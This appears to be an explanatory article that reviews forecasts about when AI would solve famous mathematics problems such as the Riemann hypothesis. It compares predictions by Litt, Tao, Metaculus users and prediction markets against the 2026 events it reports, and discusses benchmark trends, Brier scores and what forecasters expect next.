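| December 2024 | Litt and Matt Schwartz | An even bet on whether there would be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 | Schwartz won $200 |
| January 2025 | Metaculus users | March 2034 (median) for an AI, operating independently, to settle a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal | Open |
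| January 2026 | Litt | 15% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years | Proved the same year |
| January 2026 | Litt | No autonomous AI solution to any Millennium problem within ten years | Disputed |
| June 2026 | Market traders | 3% chance that the institute would award another prize before 2027 | Open, but an award is very unlikely |
| July 2026 | Metaculus users | A solution to the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s | Far too late |
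| 2026 | Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | 10% chance of a solution to another Millennium problem by the end of the year | Happened, if a certified proof counts |
| October 2026 | Tao | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in "maybe 2050" | Far too late |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus users | A solution to the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 | Too late |

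Litt's forecast about autonomous solutions is disputed because people disagree about whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used Buckmaster's approach. The Metaculus question about independent AI has the same problem and also requires a journal to publish the proof.

The market on the official prize depends more on the institute's rules than on mathematics. In June traders gave a 13% chance of an award before 2028. The rules require a two-year wait after publication, so a winning solution would have had to be published before 2026. Traders also gave a 38% chance of an award before 2030. An award by then is now plausible if a journal publishes the Riemann proof by the end of 2027 and mathematicians accept it.

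The other question on the Metaculus page was when the *Annals* would list a computer program as an author. The median answer from 29 forecasters was May 2030. The question is still open, and it has a similar problem, because the journal could publish many proofs found by AI without ever listing a program as an author.

Tao expected a long wait for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because he thought it would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI reports that he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel this in March. He suggested 2050 for a proof on about 16 October, ten days after OpenAI released its partial result. Alpöge and Claude had probably started on their proof by then, since Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they worked on it for about six weeks. Tao could still be right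 about what the proof needed, since Alpöge says he was amazed by how Claude connected ideas, but Tao misjudged how soon AI could help to find such a connection.

Other outsiders had the same disadvantage. Alpöge made his discovery late on 15 November, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and announced it five days later. The last Metaculus forecast in the table dates from about a week before the announcement.

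Claude's forecast was no better. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, it gave such an effort a 0.05% chance of success within 40 days and called any figure above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later recognised that it should have treated the question itself as a hint that somebody might already have a proof.

### Overtaking human researchers

In 2024, Epoch AI interviewed four mathematicians and asked when AI might automate most mathematical research, defined as discovering and proving new theorems without human oversight. Richard Borcherds guessed about ten years, with a lot of uncertainty. He was confident only that AI would overtake humans at research after the next year but within the next 100. His ten-year guess runs until about 2034.

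Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years, because people would first need a lot of experience working with it. He accepted that full automation might be possible within a decade if somebody invested on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The three or four years end in 2027 or 2028. The October release is evidence against his forecast if unassisted research means proving new theorems, but much weaker evidence if the research also includes choosing which theorems to prove.

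In the same interviews, Borcherds and Tao made more accurate forecasts about formalisation, a task whose steps they could already describe. Borcherds thought AI was already "pretty close" to being able to formalise a great deal of mathematics. Tao expected that within about five years he could explain a proof to an AI assistant and have it help with the Lean version. Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem about two years after the interviews, so Borcherds was right and Tao was, if anything, too cautious.

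### Benchmark trends and arguments about research

In his January interview, Litt said he gave benchmarks little weight because the same question can measure reasoning in a person and mostly knowledge in a model. Someone who doesn't know a useful intermediate result has to realise it might exist and then prove it or look it up, which takes a lot of reasoning. A model that has memorised the literature already knows the result.

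Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found some evidence for this in FrontierMath's difficulty ratings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more background or longer working, but its success did not correlate with the creativity rating. GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern. Burnham concluded that creativity, as the problem writers had rated it, wasn't what made problems hard for models.

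Litt's argument was a good reason to doubt that FrontierMath measured creativity, but it didn't imply that models would be slow to gain research ability. They might gain it for other reasons at the same time as they improved on the benchmark, or their enormous knowledge might make up for limited creativity on many open problems. Litt expected many forgotten conjectures to be resolved once trying them took few resources.

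Extrapolating early benchmark scores predicted later ones well. The best Tier 4 score rose from 13% in October 2025 to 31% in January 2026, about six points a month. A straight line at that rate reaches 100% around the end of 2026, about three months after Astra saturated the tier. This accuracy was partly luck, because faulty answer keys held down the early scores.

But predicting when a benchmark will be saturated isn't the same as predicting when AI will do research. The forum commenter was the only forecaster here who explicitly used a benchmark to predict when the first research results would come, and was wrong by years. The commenter hadn't extrapolated the scores, so the error came from misjudging the speed of progress and assuming that research would come after saturation. Litt, who distrusted benchmarks, gave a better forecast for minor conjectures but expected progress on famous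 problems to be slower than it was. These forecasts don't show that either using benchmarks or distrusting them works better.

Telling which works better would take many more forecasts. A standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the chance is the same every year, Litt's 15% over ten years implies about 1.6% for the first year. Suppose one forecaster gives a similar chance of 2%, another gives 50%, and the event happens. The first scores (0.02 − 1)², or 0.96, and the second scores 0.25, so the second looks far better on this one forecast.

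If they give the same probabilities for 50 events and only one happens, the first forecaster's average score is about 0.02, while the second's is still 0.25. One surprising proof is therefore not enough to tell which of them has better judgement.

Nearly all the forecasts about famous problems predicted slower progress than occurred, which looks like more than bad luck. But a few events between May and November settled most of the forecasts, and the forecasters could read one another's predictions, so the forecasts are closer to a handful of independent observations than to a dozen.

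People are also more likely to notice forecasts that came true. On 20 July 2026 a writer called Myk posted a story in which the Riemann hypothesis is proved on 21 November 2026, the day the Lean community certified Alpöge's proof. The story's proof fits in a tweet, whereas Alpöge's is 17 million lines long. The story also has P = NP proved in January and Gödel's theorem proved wrong in February. Without a list of all the similar posts that named a different date, we cannot tell whether the match was more than a coincidence.

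Schwartz's successful bet is better evidence because he risked money on a clear criterion. But accepting an even bet shows only that he thought he had a better than 50% chance of winning, or that he was happy to risk $200.

### What forecasters expect next

Most forecasts for reliable autonomy at low cost date from before the autumn. In April 2026, a very small prediction market on Manifold, *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems*, gave an 18% chance that by the end of 2030 a publicly available AI will be more likely than a human mathematician to solve a typical open conjecture in the same time, with neither getting help. Besiroglu's market was at 63% that month, but its criterion requires only that AI can write excellent papers in one field.

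Within a week of the Riemann proof, traders raised the market's chance that another Millennium problem, P versus NP, would be resolved before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In his post on the Riemann proof, thezvi called the rise an overreaction, although he thought 5% had been too low. He also thought that a 16% chance of a verified solution in the last 37 days of 2026 was too high.

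A high chance that AI will solve P versus NP doesn't imply that it will do research mathematics reliably or cheaply. A company could solve one famous problem by spending millions of dollars and employing leading experts, while a doctoral student with a $20 subscription still got flawed proofs of routine lemmas.

The main forecast about readable exposition since the Riemann proof is Alpöge's own prediction, in his note, that the argument will be "massively simplified, likely immediately". By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft explanation of the methods, according to unwire.hk. This is an encouraging start, although Understanding AI expects mathematicians to spend months studying the proof. Even if the forecast comes true, it wouldn't show that AI can explain its own proofs, because people may do much of the simplifying.

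Forecasters disagree more about whether AI can choose good questions. In 2024 Evan Chen, a mathematics olympiad coach, told Epoch AI that language models should be "really, really good" at generating conjectures because they can search across distant fields, whereas people have to go to conferences and hope to hear something relevant. OpenAI's model may have generated some of the October problems, but a good conjecture also has to interest somebody.

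Litt was still sceptical on 1 September 2026, a week before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. In *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), an interview for the investment firm a16z, he argued that models could calculate, combine known techniques and search enormous spaces, but struggled to build theories and identify the right questions. In January he had listed four signs that would change his mind: an interesting new definition, a conjecture about a new phenomenon, a new theory, or a technique with no clear precursor in the literature. The first three don't depend on solving an existing problem. Claude's use of theta lifts might turn out to be an example of the fourth once specialists understand it.

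His longer-term forecasts can't be judged yet. He would be surprised if automated systems didn't have an advantage over people in many areas of mathematics within 15 or 20 years. After First Proof's first round, he also told Scientific American that he expected to be doing the best work of his life in five years, with AI tools. Both forecasts could come true, because he sees his job as understanding mathematics, which he believes AI can't do for him.

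Manifold's *Will AIs be widely recognized as having developed a new, innovative, foundational* sets a stricter test for theory-building. By 2030, AI must have been the main developer of a new foundational theory, and more than ten mathematicians at American and European universities, including at least two living Fields medallists, must confirm that it is valid and useful. Bessis's definitions took years to prove useful, so an AI could develop an important theory in 2029 and still fail this test because nobody had had time to use it.
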